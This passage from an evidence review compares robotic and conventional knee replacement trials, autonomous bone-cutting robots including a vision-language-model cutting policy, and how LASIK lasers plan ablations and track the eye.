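The Australian trial RASKAL compared four groups of patients. *From My Perspective™…The Incision Point…The Robot in the Room* (Meneghini, 2026), an editorial by an American knee surgeon, summarises its results. Fourteen surgeons at 11 hospitals operated on 303 patients, using either the Mako or computer navigation, in which cameras track the bones and a screen guides the surgeon but no robotic arm restrains the saw. With each technology, some patients had functional alignment and others mechanical alignment.

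Two years later, neither choice had made a significant difference to a 12-question score for pain, function and quality of life. The difference was −2.8 points between robot and navigation (interval −6.4 to 0.9) and 0.3 points between the two kinds of alignment. RASKAL makes Davis's argument less likely to hold for the kind of personal target that surgeons already use. It does not refute the argument, because functional alignment is only one way to set a personal target and some smaller comparisons have favoured it. The trial's 303 patients were also too few to rule out a modest interaction between target and robot.

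The surgeons did notice differences during the operation. They had to release tight soft tissue in 8.1 per cent of knees with functional alignment, against 44.8 per cent with mechanical alignment. Meneghini attributes this to the alignment rather than the robot, because navigation can guide the same cuts. Among patients with functional alignment, the ligament at the back of the knee stayed intact in 94 per cent of the robotic operations and 69 per cent of the navigated ones. The robotic arm more plausibly explains this difference, since its boundary stops the blade behind the bone. The robotic operations were also 11.5 minutes shorter. This does not contradict RACER-Knee, because the comparison group in that trial had no trackers to set up.

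In both trials, the surgeon pushed the saw in every operation, so neither tested whether a surgeon or a machine should control it. RASKAL comes closest to testing this, because a computer tracked the bones in both groups and only one group had the robotic arm. To test it directly, investigators would have to keep the plan, tracking and implant the same and change only whether a hand or a motor drives the blade forward.

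### Studies with better results for the robot

One randomised trial, reported by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues in *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, favoured a handheld robot that needs no CT scan over conventional instruments. The results are preliminary and cover one year. The tool differs from the Mako, so this result and the Mako findings could both be right. But RACER-Knee and RASKAL randomised 642 patients between them and neither found a benefit that patients noticed, so it is sensible to wait for a second handheld trial with masking as strict as RACER-Knee's.

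Robots have usually looked better in studies without random assignment. Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, looked back at 181 patients in Brazil and used the same questionnaire as RACER-Knee. The robotic group scored 72.5 and the conventional group 61.8. The 10.7-point gap is more than twice the largest benefit inside RACER-Knee's interval. But the researchers grouped patients by type of prosthesis rather than at random, so the patients or the implants may have differed as well as the method.

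Metcalfe and Davis had seen more encouraging evidence before their trial reported. They had worked on *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review that pooled earlier studies. A later pooled analysis, *Efficacy of MAKO robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, found better leg alignment and knee scores with the Mako, but no significant difference in pain, range of movement or the Forgotten Joint Score.

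Measuring the ligaments more carefully has not obviously helped either. OrthoEvidence, a service that appraises orthopaedic research, describes a trial in which surgeons used a robot to measure how far the joint opened on each side. After two years, these patients had no better outcomes or alignment than those who had conventional surgery.

*National evidence linking robotic total knee arthroplasty to reduced 90-day readmissions*, an American study of nearly 97,000 patients, is the largest with favourable results. Within 90 days, 5.0 per cent of patients who had robotic surgery were readmitted to hospital, against 6.5 per cent of the others. RACER-Knee was far too small to detect a difference of that size. However, the robotic group also had less pneumonia, which a straighter bone cut seems unlikely to prevent. Perhaps healthier patients, or patients at better-run hospitals, were more likely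 to get the robot. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but unrecorded differences could remain.

### Repeat operations

Better alignment might make an implant last longer even if the patient notices no difference in the first year. Operations to repair or replace an implant, called revisions, are rare enough that researchers usually have to look for them in national registers.

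In two studies published in the *BMJ* in October 2026, researchers at Queen Mary University of London and elsewhere used the UK's National Joint Registry to analyse more than a million hip and knee replacements from 2018 to 2024, adjusting for known differences between the patients. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic hip and knee surgery does not reduce risk of repeat surgery* (2026) reports no difference in early repeat surgery between robotic and conventional knee replacement. In hips, robotic surgery was associated with fewer repeat operations for badly positioned implants, but not with fewer overall.

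Data from Finland's register show a similar result. Mäkelä (2026), in *Early revision rate in robotic-assisted versus conventional total knee arthroplasty*, matched 1,318 Mako operations with 1,318 conventional ones. After a year, 99.1 per cent of the robotic knees and 98.6 per cent of the conventional ones had needed no revision, a difference that chance could easily explain. The robotic group did have fewer revisions for infection (hazard ratio 0.29, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.90), but that result is based on very few patients, since the percentages imply only about 30 revisions of any kind across both groups.

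These results don't show how patients fare after ten or fifteen years. The RACER-Knee investigators will follow their 339 patients for ten years, though that may be too few people to show a difference in uncommon outcomes.

The case for robots is stronger in partial knee replacement, where the implant is small, the margin for error is narrow and revisions have historically been more common. *Comparative analysis of revision causes*, which pooled 15 studies of 30,099 partial replacements, found that conventional operations had 1.58 times the revision rate of robotic ones. An October 2026 review, *Navigation-Assisted and Robotic Total Hip, Knee, and Unicompartmental Arthroplasty*, cites a randomised trial in which none of the robotic patients needed further surgery within five years, compared with 9 per cent of the others, though the two groups rated their knees equally. The review also cites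 a matched study that found no difference at two years, and Australian register data showing fewer revisions overall after robotic partial replacement but more for infection, the opposite of the Finnish result for total knees. Most of this evidence comes from non-randomised studies, so the advantage is promising but not yet established.

### Cost and use

Health economists judge whether a treatment is worth its price by dividing its extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) it brings, where one QALY is a year in full health. Sagoo, Clement and Gil-Rojas (2025) set out to estimate this ratio for the UK in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of robotic-arm assisted versus manual total knee arthroplasty*. They worked alongside a randomised trial and costed each patient's care individually.

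The RACER-Knee investigators found no health gain over the first year to offset the extra £950, and they concluded that the robot was not cost-effective under current NHS limits. At an illustrative limit of £25,000 per QALY, justifying that cost would require a gain of 0.038 QALYs, or about two weeks in full health. That is a small gain for an operation meant to last many years, and a modest reduction in later revisions might provide part of it. The cost per operation also depends on how often a hospital uses the robot, because introducing one costs around £1 million, according to Healthcare in Europe.

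Meneghini estimates that using a robot in the United States adds roughly $2,600 to the cost of each knee replacement compared with manual instruments. He cites a projection that surgeons there will use robots in 70 per cent of knee replacements by 2030. With about 700,000 replacements a year, that would add some $1.3 billion to annual costs.

Surgeons now use robots in 6 per cent of knee replacements in the UK, 16 per cent in the US and 42 per cent in Australia, according to the University of Warwick. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Knieendoprothetik* (2026) gives 41 per cent for Australia. The UK share is roughly 7,000 operations a year, based on the 115,000 knee procedures that NICE reports for 2023. That number will probably rise because the NHS plans to increase robotic surgery of all kinds sevenfold by 2035.

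## Knee robots that cut the bone themselves

Some knee robots drive the cutter themselves, unlike those in RACER-Knee and RASKAL, where a surgeon pushed the saw in every operation. One of them, ROBODOC, was the first robot in orthopaedic surgery. Surgeons began using it in 1992, thirteen years before the Mako reached the US market, initially for hip replacements and later for knees. In 2014 its maker, Curexo Technology, became THINK Surgical and renamed the robot TSolution One.

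The surgeon plans the cuts and starts this robot, which then removes the bone without anyone pushing it. All of the bone cutting is therefore supervised execution, whereas the Mako moves by itself only on the way to the bone.

### How TSolution One prepares a knee

In *THINK surgical TSolution-One (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017) explain that the plan starts with X-rays and a CT scan. At a workstation, the surgeon then spends 15 to 20 minutes placing virtual implants on three-dimensional models of the bones, aiming for a straight line from hip to ankle. The surgeon can choose among implants from different manufacturers.

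In the operating room, the team straps the leg into a foot holder and a thigh support, and the surgeon opens the knee. The team then checks that the knee lies within the cutter's reach. The surgeon drives pins across the lower end of the thigh bone and the upper end of the shin bone and connects them to a frame on the robot, so that the bones and the robot form one rigid structure.

Registration works on the same principle as with the Mako. The surgeon touches points on both bones, and the computer works out where the cutter has to go.

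The surgeon now starts the robot. A spinning cutter mills away the planned parts of one bone and then the other, while water cools the surface and washes out the debris. Milling takes longer than sawing. While the robot cuts, the surgeon holds a button that can override it.

The surgeon also has to protect the soft tissue around the bone. The robot can't detect what kind of tissue it is cutting, so it follows its path through whatever is there. If a tendon drifts towards the cutter, the surgeon must pull it aside or stop the machine. The Mako can't distinguish tissues either, but a surgeon pushing its saw can feel a change in resistance. With TSolution One, the surgeon can't feel that change and has to see the problem in time.

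A THINK Surgical employee is also in the room to control the robot and clear its errors. The surgeon holds the override button but relies on this employee to run much of the machine.

### When the bone moves

Monitors attached to the leg detect movement of the bone. If they register any, the robot pauses the milling and sounds an alarm, according to *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots. The Mako instead shifts the virtual boundary along with the leg, and the surgeon carries on. TSolution One's path fits only if the bone stays still, so after a real shift the surgeon has to match the bone to the plan again before the robot can safely continue.

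Clamping the leg makes the robot's task simpler but may contribute to blood clots. Liow and colleagues report that 6.5 per cent of patients in a Singapore group developed a clot in a calf vein after the robotic operation. The surgeons thought the rigid positioning might be responsible and recommended more padding.

The order of the steps is a bigger limitation. A surgeon using the Mako tests the ligaments and adjusts the planned cuts before any bone is removed. Liow and colleagues describe the surgeon balancing the soft tissue after TSolution One has milled the bone. If the knee is too tight on one side, the surgeon can still release a ligament, but the robot has already cut the bone to a plan made without that information. Liow and colleagues wanted future versions to let the surgeon change the plan during the operation.

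### Abandoned operations

In its early use, the robot failed to finish many operations. The most common problem was a workspace error, which occurs when the robot calculates that part of the knee is outside the cutter's range. The team can sometimes fix this by repositioning the leg or the robot. Otherwise the surgeon switches to conventional instruments, and the patient has had the extra CT scan without benefit.

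The review *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* lists 22 abandoned procedures from a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues. Surgeons abandoned two during planning, five after the anaesthetic but before the first incision, five after opening the knee and ten after milling had begun. The rate is less clear. The review gives a total of 62 knee operations, which would make the rate 35 per cent, but Liow and colleagues cite the same study for a rate of 22 per cent. Perhaps one figure includes hip operations and the other does not.

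The ten late failures matter most for supervision. If the surgeon takes over before milling, the operation takes longer but the bone is still intact. Once milling has begun, the surgeon has to finish a partly shaped bone with a different method. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10 per cent of their own cases. In one of these patients, the shin-bone part of the implant sat too far towards the outer side of the knee, and surgeons had to replace it 20 months later. The group attributed this error to the abandoned robotic procedure.

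Liow and colleagues put early revisions caused by such technical errors at 3.2 per cent, and revisions for infection at the same rate. These percentages look more precise than they are, because each probably represents a single patient in a group of 31. A second patient would raise the rate to 6.5 per cent.

They also cite a 2003 comparison of robotic and manual hip replacement by Honl and colleagues as evidence that the previous generation of the robot led to more infections. They regard the risk in knees as uncertain. Long operations make infection more likely, and one study they cite puts the critical duration for a knee replacement at 127 minutes. Their own operations took 91 minutes on average after a learning period of about 15 cases. Other hospitals may have been slower. The review of complications cites a study by Jeon and colleagues in which the tourniquet stayed on 45 minutes longer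 in robotic operations than in conventional ones.

### How accurately the robot mills

When the robot does finish, it usually leaves the bone close to the planned shape. The most detailed measurements come from *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues, 2021), in which three surgeons each planned and supervised the robotic cutting of ten artificial knees. One had more than 15 years of independent practice in knee replacement, one had about five, and the third was a trainee who did not yet operate alone. None had used a knee robot before.

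The researchers embedded small metal beads in the artificial bones and scanned them before and after cutting to compare each cut with its plan in three directions and three angles. No error on any knee reached three millimetres or three degrees, the usual limits for an outlier. The typical angular error stayed below 0.8 degrees.

The robot was less accurate in depth. Its cuts on the thigh bone lay on average 1.63 millimetres too far up the bone, with a spread (standard deviation) of only 0.55 millimetres. The average squared error splits into a constant part and a variable part:

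1.63² + 0.55² = 2.66 + 0.30 = 2.96

About 90 per cent of the total error is constant. Engineers can correct this part much more easily than random error because it recurs on every knee.

In a patient, however, an uncorrected offset of this size could leave the knee too tight when bent. The cut on the thigh bone was typically 1.6 millimetres too high and the cut on the shin bone 0.4 millimetres too low, so together they would widen the gap between the bones by about two millimetres when the knee is straight. When the knee is bent, the gap would widen by only about 0.7 millimetres, because a different face of the thigh bone borders it. A plastic insert two millimetres thicker would fill the gap in the straight knee but would be about 1.3 millimetres too thick for the bent knee.

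Experience made little difference to accuracy. The median results of any two surgeons differed by less than 0.8 millimetres and 0.5 degrees, and the trainee did no worse than the others. The robot cut the bone, where a surgeon's skill with a saw would otherwise show, but the surgeons still did the registration by hand. Cosendey and colleagues suspect that the remaining differences came from how each surgeon touched the registration points. The artificial knees had no cartilage, ligaments or blood, which makes registration and supervision easier than in a patient.

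### What the trials in patients found

Several studies of the ROBODOC line report that no robotic knee replacement left the leg more than three degrees from straight. In the Singapore comparison, 19.4 per cent of conventional replacements did. The robot also avoided notching the front of the thigh bone, which happened in 10.3 per cent of conventional operations.

Patients noticed less of a difference. Park and Lee found equal knee scores after an average of four years. Song and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which patients had both knees replaced in one session, one with a robot and the other conventionally. Comparing knees in the same person removes many differences between patients, such as anxiety, weight and speed of healing. The robotic knees scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

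Liow and colleagues followed the patients in their randomised trial for two years. The robotic group did better on three of the eight scales in a general health questionnaire: general health, vitality and the effect of emotional problems on daily life. Knee function did not differ significantly. They suggest that the better scores may be an early sign of the benefits of good alignment. That seems optimistic, because one or two of the eight scales may differ by luck, and it is hard to see why a straighter leg would help with emotional problems without first improving the knee.

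A much larger randomised trial, by Kim and colleagues, compared 975 robotic knee replacements with 990 conventional ones. The review of complications lists greater blood loss during surgery among the robot's drawbacks in that trial.

These results resemble those of RACER-Knee, although here a motor drove the cutter, whereas in RACER-Knee the surgeon pushed a saw inside a boundary. In both cases, the leg came closer to the plan but the patient felt little benefit. This fits the explanation that the target limits the result more than the cutting does. The trials don't show whether a motor or a surgeon should move the tool, because none compared TSolution One with a robot that the surgeon pushes.

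The price is another obstacle. At the Singapore hospital, the robot cost $800,000 to buy and another $1,500 for each patient. Liow and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown it to be cost-effective, because there was too little evidence on how long the implants last.

### Monogram's mBôs

The newest robot of this type, mBôs, uses a saw instead of a milling cutter. Monogram Technologies, a Texas company, developed a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous version, both of which rely on a CT scan.

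The FDA cleared the semi-autonomous version in March 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 Zimmer Biomet, which had just bought Monogram, expected to sell this version with its own implants by early 2027.

The fully autonomous version is at an earlier stage. Surgeons first used it on a patient in July 2025, at Krishna Shalby Hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The operation was part of a trial planned to include 102 knee replacements at several Indian hospitals, with three months of follow-up, according to BONEZONE's *Monogram Marks First Autonomous Saw-Based Robotic Knee Replacement*.

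Monogram's announcements call one version semi-autonomous and the other fully autonomous, but they don't explain who moves the saw in the first, or whether the surgeon has to hold down a control while the second is cutting. Its chief executive, Benjamin Sexson, said that the system in Ahmedabad had "executed the plan", and that the surgeon had checked the looseness of the ligaments and the alignment of the leg. This suggests that the robot made the cuts and the surgeon judged the result. If the surgeon also approved the plan beforehand, the operation was supervised execution, like one with TSolution One, and "fully autonomous" describes only the cutting.

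Monogram called the operation the first fully autonomous *saw-based* knee replacement on a live patient. The words "saw-based" matter because ROBODOC had already been milling patients' bones by itself for years. When Zimmer Biomet announced its purchase of Monogram in July 2025, it left those words out and said it expected to become "the first and only company in orthopedics" with a fully autonomous robot. That can be true only if "fully autonomous" means more than driving the cutter along an approved plan, and the announcement does not define the term.

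A robotic saw could plausibly shorten the operation because it removes a slice of bone in one pass, while a milling cutter has to grind away the whole volume. But the blade can bend, as it can with the Mako, and a robot that pushes the saw by itself would need some way to detect this.

So far, the favourable statements about the autonomous version come from the people who made it. MedTech Dive reported that Monogram's founder, Douglas Unis, called the first operation "flawless". He and Sexson were speaking while the sale of their company was pending. The buyer, Zimmer Biomet, paid about $177 million up front and promised shareholders up to $12.37 more per share if Monogram's technology meets certain development, regulatory and sales targets by 2030. Zimmer Biomet was more cautious and spoke of the "potential" to increase safety, efficiency and outcomes.

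Neither company appears to have published results from the Indian trial. Even good results would answer only some of the questions. If none of the 102 patients suffered a particular serious injury, the true risk could still be as high as about

3 / 102 = 2.9 per cent

by the usual rule of thumb for a 95 per cent upper limit. Three months is long enough to discover badly placed cuts, wound problems and many early infections, but not loosening of the implant. The announcements also mention no comparison group, without which the trial could not show that the robot does better than a surgeon with a saw.

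On a call with investors in August 2026, Zimmer Biomet's chief executive, Ivan Tornos, said he expected the company to file a 510(k) application for Monogram's system "in the very near future". He did not say which version. The semi-autonomous one is more likely, because the company plans to sell it with its own implants.

### "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy"

On 6 November 2026 Zimmer Biomet introduced Surgeon-Guided Autonomy, which it called a new technology category. Eleven days later, two of its executives explained the idea at a health technology conference in Las Vegas. Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026) gives the fullest account.

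Under this concept, software would use information about the patient to simulate different options before the operation. During the operation, equipment would help with defined tasks under the surgeon's supervision. Afterwards, data from phones, wearable sensors and some implants would show how the patient was recovering, and the system would use these data to improve plans for later patients. Shawn St. Pierre, who markets the company's robots, said the system is meant to take over the surgeon's burden but never the surgeon's judgment.

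His colleague Jonathan Vigdorchik, a surgeon, said he wants such a system because he still carries some measurements into the operating room on paper and, after about 10,000 operations, plans the next one partly by trying to remember how similar patients did.

As Health Data Management points out, the presentation set out a design goal and did not show that any single system can do all this today. The middle part, performing a defined task under a surgeon's supervision, is the least new because ROBODOC has done this since the 1990s. It is also unclear from the phrase "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" alone whether a machine or a hand would move the saw.

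The plan to learn from recovery data is more interesting, because records of thousands of plans and recoveries might help to resolve the uncertainty about which target is best for a given knee. The records could also mislead, because surgeons choose their plans to suit the patient. If people with badly deformed knees tend to get one kind of alignment and recover slowly, software might attribute the slow recovery to the alignment when the deformity caused it. To separate the two, researchers would need randomised comparisons or very good records of why each surgeon chose each plan.

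Judgement is also harder to separate from the burden than the slogan makes it sound. Vigdorchik himself said that the feel of the soft tissue during surgery can force a change of plan, however careful the preparation. Surgeons get some of that information by pushing the saw and handling the knee. If a machine takes over that work, the company will need to give the surgeon another way to notice that the plan no longer fits.

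### ArthroCut and a learned cutting policy

TSolution One follows a path it calculates in advance. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried a neural network, called a policy, that generates the robot's next command based on observations of the operation as it unfolds.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general AI model with 32 billion parameters that processes images and text. They recorded 21 complete knee replacements that surgeons performed with a commercial robot. The recordings contained 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images, along with the tracked positions of the bones and the tool, the state of the robot's joints and the commands it received. The researchers also gave the model each patient's CT and MR scans. They trained it to predict each recorded command from everything that came before it.

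The commands are short pieces of text that a person can read. Each one tells the robot to move to a position, align with a plane or cut, using a value from a fixed set. A filter blocks commands that break certain rules, such as a cut command sent before the model has aligned the tool correctly.

The policy chooses how to carry out a planned cut, one command at a time, using visual input and measurements. The planned planes are part of its input, so it does not decide where to cut the bone. In the examples that Lu and colleagues show, a written instruction also specifies which cut to make. Of the systems in this section, this one comes closest to choosing its own next step, but only among small steps within a plan that someone else has made.

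Lu and colleagues tested it on a bench, with artificial bone and a knee prosthesis, in seven runs of six cuts each. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs. The cut across the top of the shin bone and one of the slanting cuts at the back of the thigh bone succeeded in four of seven. (The text blames both slanting cuts, front and back, for the lower scores, but the table of results and a visible gap under the shin-bone part point to the shin bone instead.) The average over the six cuts is

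(4 × 7/7 + 2 × 4/7) / 6 = 0.86

which is the 86 per cent success rate in the summary of the work. A patient needs all six cuts, though. If the failures on the two weaker cuts fell in the same three runs, four of the seven knees came out right. If they fell in different runs, only one did.

The test for success was lenient as well. Lu and colleagues measured how far the cut surface lay from the planned one and accepted an average of up to 1.5 millimetres over the six planes. Five cuts with an error of one millimetre and a sixth with an error of four would pass. A tilted cut could also pass. If a flat cut 60 millimetres wide is rotated about its middle by an angle θ, its distance from the plan is zero at the centre and greatest at the edges, and averages 15 × tan θ millimetres. This average reaches 1.5 millimetres only at 5.7 degrees, nearly twice the three degrees at which surgeons usually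 call a cut an outlier.

Other learned policies did much worse on the same test. The best of them succeeded at most four times in seven on any cut, and never on two of the cuts. Lu and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. With neither the scans nor the synchronised live data from the operation, the success rate fell to 5 per cent. Adding only the scans raised it to 12 per cent, while adding only the live data raised it to 68 per cent. The policy evidently relies far more on the current positions of the bone and the tool than on prior scans of the patient's anatomy.

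The policy depends on calibrated cameras and stable tracking, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to drifting sensors and to markers that briefly disappear from view. Blood and soft tissue, which were absent from the bench tests, would make both problems more likely. The model also needs about 0.3 seconds to produce each command. A tool moving at five millimetres a second would travel 1.5 millimetres in that time, which equals the entire permitted error. The robot moves, aligns and cuts in separate steps, so it need not move unguided between commands, but a faster safety system would still have to stop the saw if the leg slipped.

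## How a LASIK laser reshapes the cornea under a surgeon's supervision

The excimer laser in LASIK removes corneal tissue with pulses of ultraviolet light, a process called ablation. It works much faster than a knee robot, typically finishing in about ten seconds, but on an eye that nobody can fix in place. The ablation is supervised execution, like the milling by TSolution One, except that the patient is awake and has to help by staring at a light.

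### Measuring the eye and choosing the treatment

LASIK changes how strongly the cornea bends light. In a short-sighted (myopic) eye, light from distant objects focuses in front of the retina, so the laser has to flatten the cornea. Eye specialists measure the error in dioptres. A person with four dioptres of myopia sees clearly only up to a quarter of a metre away. Many eyes also have astigmatism, meaning they bend light more strongly in one direction than another. A prescription therefore has three numbers: the sphere (the main correction), the cylinder (the amount of astigmatism) and the axis (its direction).

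The patient helps produce these numbers, called the manifest refraction, by looking through a series of lenses and saying which is clearest. Instruments then map the shape and thickness of the cornea, and some also measure how the whole eye distorts light. Contact lenses can make these measurements inaccurate because they alter the cornea's shape for weeks. In *What should I expect before, during, and after surgery?*, the FDA advises patients to stop wearing soft lenses two weeks before the first examination and hard ones four weeks before.

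The surgeon first decides whether to operate. Reasons against surgery include severe dry eye, uncontrolled glaucoma and keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. Some patients do better with an artificial lens inside the eye. If LASIK is suitable, the surgeon chooses the type of treatment and the diameter of the optical zone, the area in which the laser will make the full correction. Someone then types the prescription into the laser's computer, or a measuring instrument sends it there directly, and software calculates the shape to remove. The surgeon can change any part of the plan up to this point.

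### How deep the laser has to go

Surgeons estimate the depth at the centre of the zone with the Munnerlyn formula, which EyeWiki's *Calculation for LASIK Ablation* gives as

t ≈ S² × D / 3

where t is the depth in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), S is the diameter of the zone in millimetres and D is the correction in dioptres.

The formula comes from simple geometry. As Healio (2011) explains, one can treat the tissue that the laser removes as a thin contact lens made of cornea. The front of the cornea is roughly part of a sphere with radius R. Across a zone of diameter S, its centre stands above its edge by about

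h ≈ S² / 8R

A flatter cornea has a larger radius, so its centre stands less high. If the laser changes the radius from R₁ to R₂ without lowering the edge of the zone, the depth at the centre is the difference between the two heights:

t ≈ (S² / 8) × (1/R₁ − 1/R₂)

A surface with refractive index n bends light with a power of (n − 1)/R. The correction is the change in that power:

D = (n − 1) × (1/R₁ − 1/R₂)

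The index of the cornea is about 1.376. Putting D/0.376 in place of the last bracket in the equation for t gives

t ≈ S² × D / (8 × 0.376) = S² × D / 3.01

Since one dioptre is one per metre, a diameter in millimetres gives a depth in micrometres. For a 6 mm zone and four dioptres of myopia, the laser has to remove

6² × 4 / 3 = 48 micrometres

Widening the zone to 7 mm would raise this to 65 micrometres for the same correction, because the formula squares the diameter.

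The surgeon needs the ablation depth to work out how much cornea will remain. In *Refractive outcome and visual quality of Ray-Tracing Guided LASIK* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the patients' corneas were 544 micrometres thick on average, and the surgeon set the flap to 110 micrometres. An ablation of 48 micrometres would leave 544 − 110 − 48 = 386 micrometres under the flap. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for one current laser, the WaveLight EX500, rules out the operation if less than 250 micrometres would remain. A cornea that is too thin may slowly bulge forward, a complication called ectasia.

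The formula always underestimates the depth of tissue removed, which makes its error unsafe. *Corneal tissue ablation depth and the Munnerlyn formula* shows that this error grows with the fourth power of the zone's diameter. For a cornea with a typical radius of 7.8 mm, exact geometry gives 53 micrometres in the example instead of 48. Healio (2000) reports that a surgeon, Moran, found the usual approximations to be 15 to 30 per cent too low, which would put the true depth between 56 and 69 micrometres. These differences don't matter with 386 micrometres to spare, but on a thin cornea that needs a strong correction, 20 micrometres could decide whether the surgeon should operate.

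### The flap and the pedal

The patient lies under the machine with numbing drops in the eye and a small instrument holding the lids apart. To make the flap with a femtosecond laser, the surgeon flattens the cornea with a clear plate and starts the laser, usually with a foot pedal. Its extremely short pulses create thousands of tiny bubbles inside the cornea, which join up and separate a thin layer from the tissue below. The machine cuts the flap to a thickness the surgeon has chosen. Some surgeons instead use a microkeratome, a motorised blade that runs on a suction ring. The surgeon then lifts the flap by hand, folds it back on its hinge and dries the exposed surface.

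The surgeon positions the eye under the excimer laser, chooses the centre of the treatment and asks the patient to stare at a light. According to the FDA, someone who can't stare at a fixed object for at least 60 seconds may not be a good candidate, although the laser usually fires for much less time.

The surgeon starts the ablation by pressing a pedal. With the Dishler laser, an early system that Innolitics describes, the operator lined up the eye and pressed a pedal, while a computer controlled the size and energy of the beam. The laser fires only while the pedal is down, and pressing harder doesn't make the pulses stronger or faster or change where they land. The surgeon can lift the foot to stop the laser, realign the eye, and press again to continue.

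According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Carl Zeiss's MEL 80 laser system, the surgeon entered the data and watched the progress on a screen, but had no access to the unit that controlled the laser.

Stopping a LASIK laser halfway leaves a partial correction, which the surgeon has to complete or repair later. Once the laser finishes, the surgeon puts the flap back by hand. The flap needs no stitches, but the patient wears a shield to avoid rubbing it out of place.

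### From a shape to a pattern of pulses

The 48 micrometres in the example apply only at the centre. At a distance of r millimetres from it, the depth is roughly

t(r) ≈ 48 × (1 − r²/3²)

so the laser removes 36 micrometres halfway out and nothing at the edge. Real lasers depart from this curve. The method in *Wavefront-optimized ablation profiles* removes up to 35 per cent more tissue in a ring between the centre and the edge, to counter optical distortions that the simpler shape would add. For myopia, the depth at the centre stays the same.

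The computer has to build this shape out of small spots. Each pulse of the WaveLight EX500 covers an area 0.95 mm across, and mirrors aim 500 pulses every second. A patent, *Laser beam delivery and eye tracking system*, describes a pattern in which the pulses overlap but have different centres, and the laser goes over the deeper areas again. Consecutive pulses land at least a beam's width apart, because each throws up a small cloud of debris that would interfere with the next. According to *Excimer laser 6th generation*, recent lasers also avoid each spot for a short time after a pulse so that the tissue can cool.

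Abdelmotaal, Mostafa and colleagues (2025), in *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis*, recorded 2,435 treatments with the EX500. The median ablation took 10 or 11 seconds, which is about 5,000 pulses. The lens-shaped piece in the example has a volume of

½ × π × 3² × 0.048 = 0.68 cubic millimetres

If the laser removes this tissue in 5,000 pulses, each pulse removes a layer about 0.2 micrometres deep on average. One stray pulse then hardly matters, but an error that shifts every pulse in the same direction does. Single pulses used to matter more because there were fewer of them. Shimmick, Yee and Cutrer (2003), in *The VISX STAR S3™ ActiveTrak™ Eye Tracker*, put the usual number at between 100 and 1,000.

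### How the eye tracker follows the eye

Even a patient who stares at the light makes small, involuntary eye movements. An eye tracker, typically an infrared camera connected to a computer, takes pictures of the eye and finds the pupil in each one, and the laser's mirrors turn to adjust the aim of the next pulse. The eye keeps moving during these steps, so the pulse misses by roughly the eye's speed multiplied by the time they take.

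The front of the cornea lies about 12 mm from the point around which the eye turns. If the eye turns at 100 degrees a second, or 1.75 radians a second, the cornea moves at 12 × 1.75 = 21 mm a second. A delay of 2 milliseconds then gives an error of

21 × 0.002 = 0.04 mm

which is small beside a spot almost 1 mm wide. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second leaves a gap of nearly 17 milliseconds between them:

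21 × 0.0167 = 0.35 mm

That is more than a third of the spot's width. According to the patent, the eye's quick jumps, called saccades, last 10 to 20 milliseconds and typically measure up to one degree. A one-degree jump moves the cornea by 0.2 mm and may be over before a slow camera takes its next picture.

Current trackers are much faster. The EX500 samples the eye's position about 1,050 times a second and responds in as little as 2.5 milliseconds. The Teneo 317, a Bausch + Lomb laser, takes 1,740 pictures a second, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023). These trackers are still too slow for the fastest eye movements. Abdelmotaal and colleagues cite a corneal speed of around 150 mm a second. At that speed, a delay of 2.5 milliseconds would put a pulse 0.38 mm out of place.

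The laser therefore also needs rules for when not to fire. The EX500 checks the eye's position against another image before it releases a pulse. John Chang, a Hong Kong surgeon, described the rules for an older Bausch & Lomb laser in CRSToday Europe's *Active Rotational Eye Tracker Corrects for Intraoperative Rotation*. That laser paused if the pupil moved more than 1.5 mm from its starting point, if the eye moved faster than 24 mm a second, or if its height changed by more than half a millimetre. An eye moving at 21 mm a second would have been just under the speed limit, but the system's total delay of up to 6.6 milliseconds could have put pulses up to about 0.14 mm off target. Surgeons can stop the laser if a patient looks away, but they can't spot individual misplaced pulses when the pulses are two milliseconds apart.

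Sources once disagreed about how fast an eye tracker needs to be. NASA's *The Right Track for Vision Correction* (2003) put the minimum at 1,000 measurements a second and praised a laser-radar tracker that made 4,000 and grew out of work on docking spacecraft. In the same year Scott MacRae, an American surgeon, reported in CRSToday's *Customized Ablation Platforms* that correcting the aim once a second would have captured 96 per cent of the eye movement in nine treated eyes. Both may be right, since slow drift can account for most of the movement and a few quick jumps for the rest. Neither source was neutral, because NASA had funded the technology it praised and MacRae was a consultant to two companies that made other lasers.

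### When the eye rolls

The eye also rolls slightly around the line of sight when a person lies down. Instruments usually measure the eye while the patient is sitting, so the laser may apply the plan at the wrong angle. *Excimer Laser Surgery* points out that a tracker that follows only the centre of the pupil can't detect this roll, because the centre may stay where it was.

Rolling makes no difference to a round correction, but it matters for astigmatism. If the laser applies a cylinder of C dioptres at an angle θ from the right axis, the astigmatism left over is

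2 × C × sin θ

A rotational error of 7 degrees leaves 24 per cent of the original astigmatism, and an error of 15 degrees leaves 52 per cent. Chang gives similar figures of 25 and 50 per cent. He cites an average eye roll of 4.3 degrees, which would leave 15 per cent. In a quarter of patients, the eye rolled by 7 to 16 degrees.

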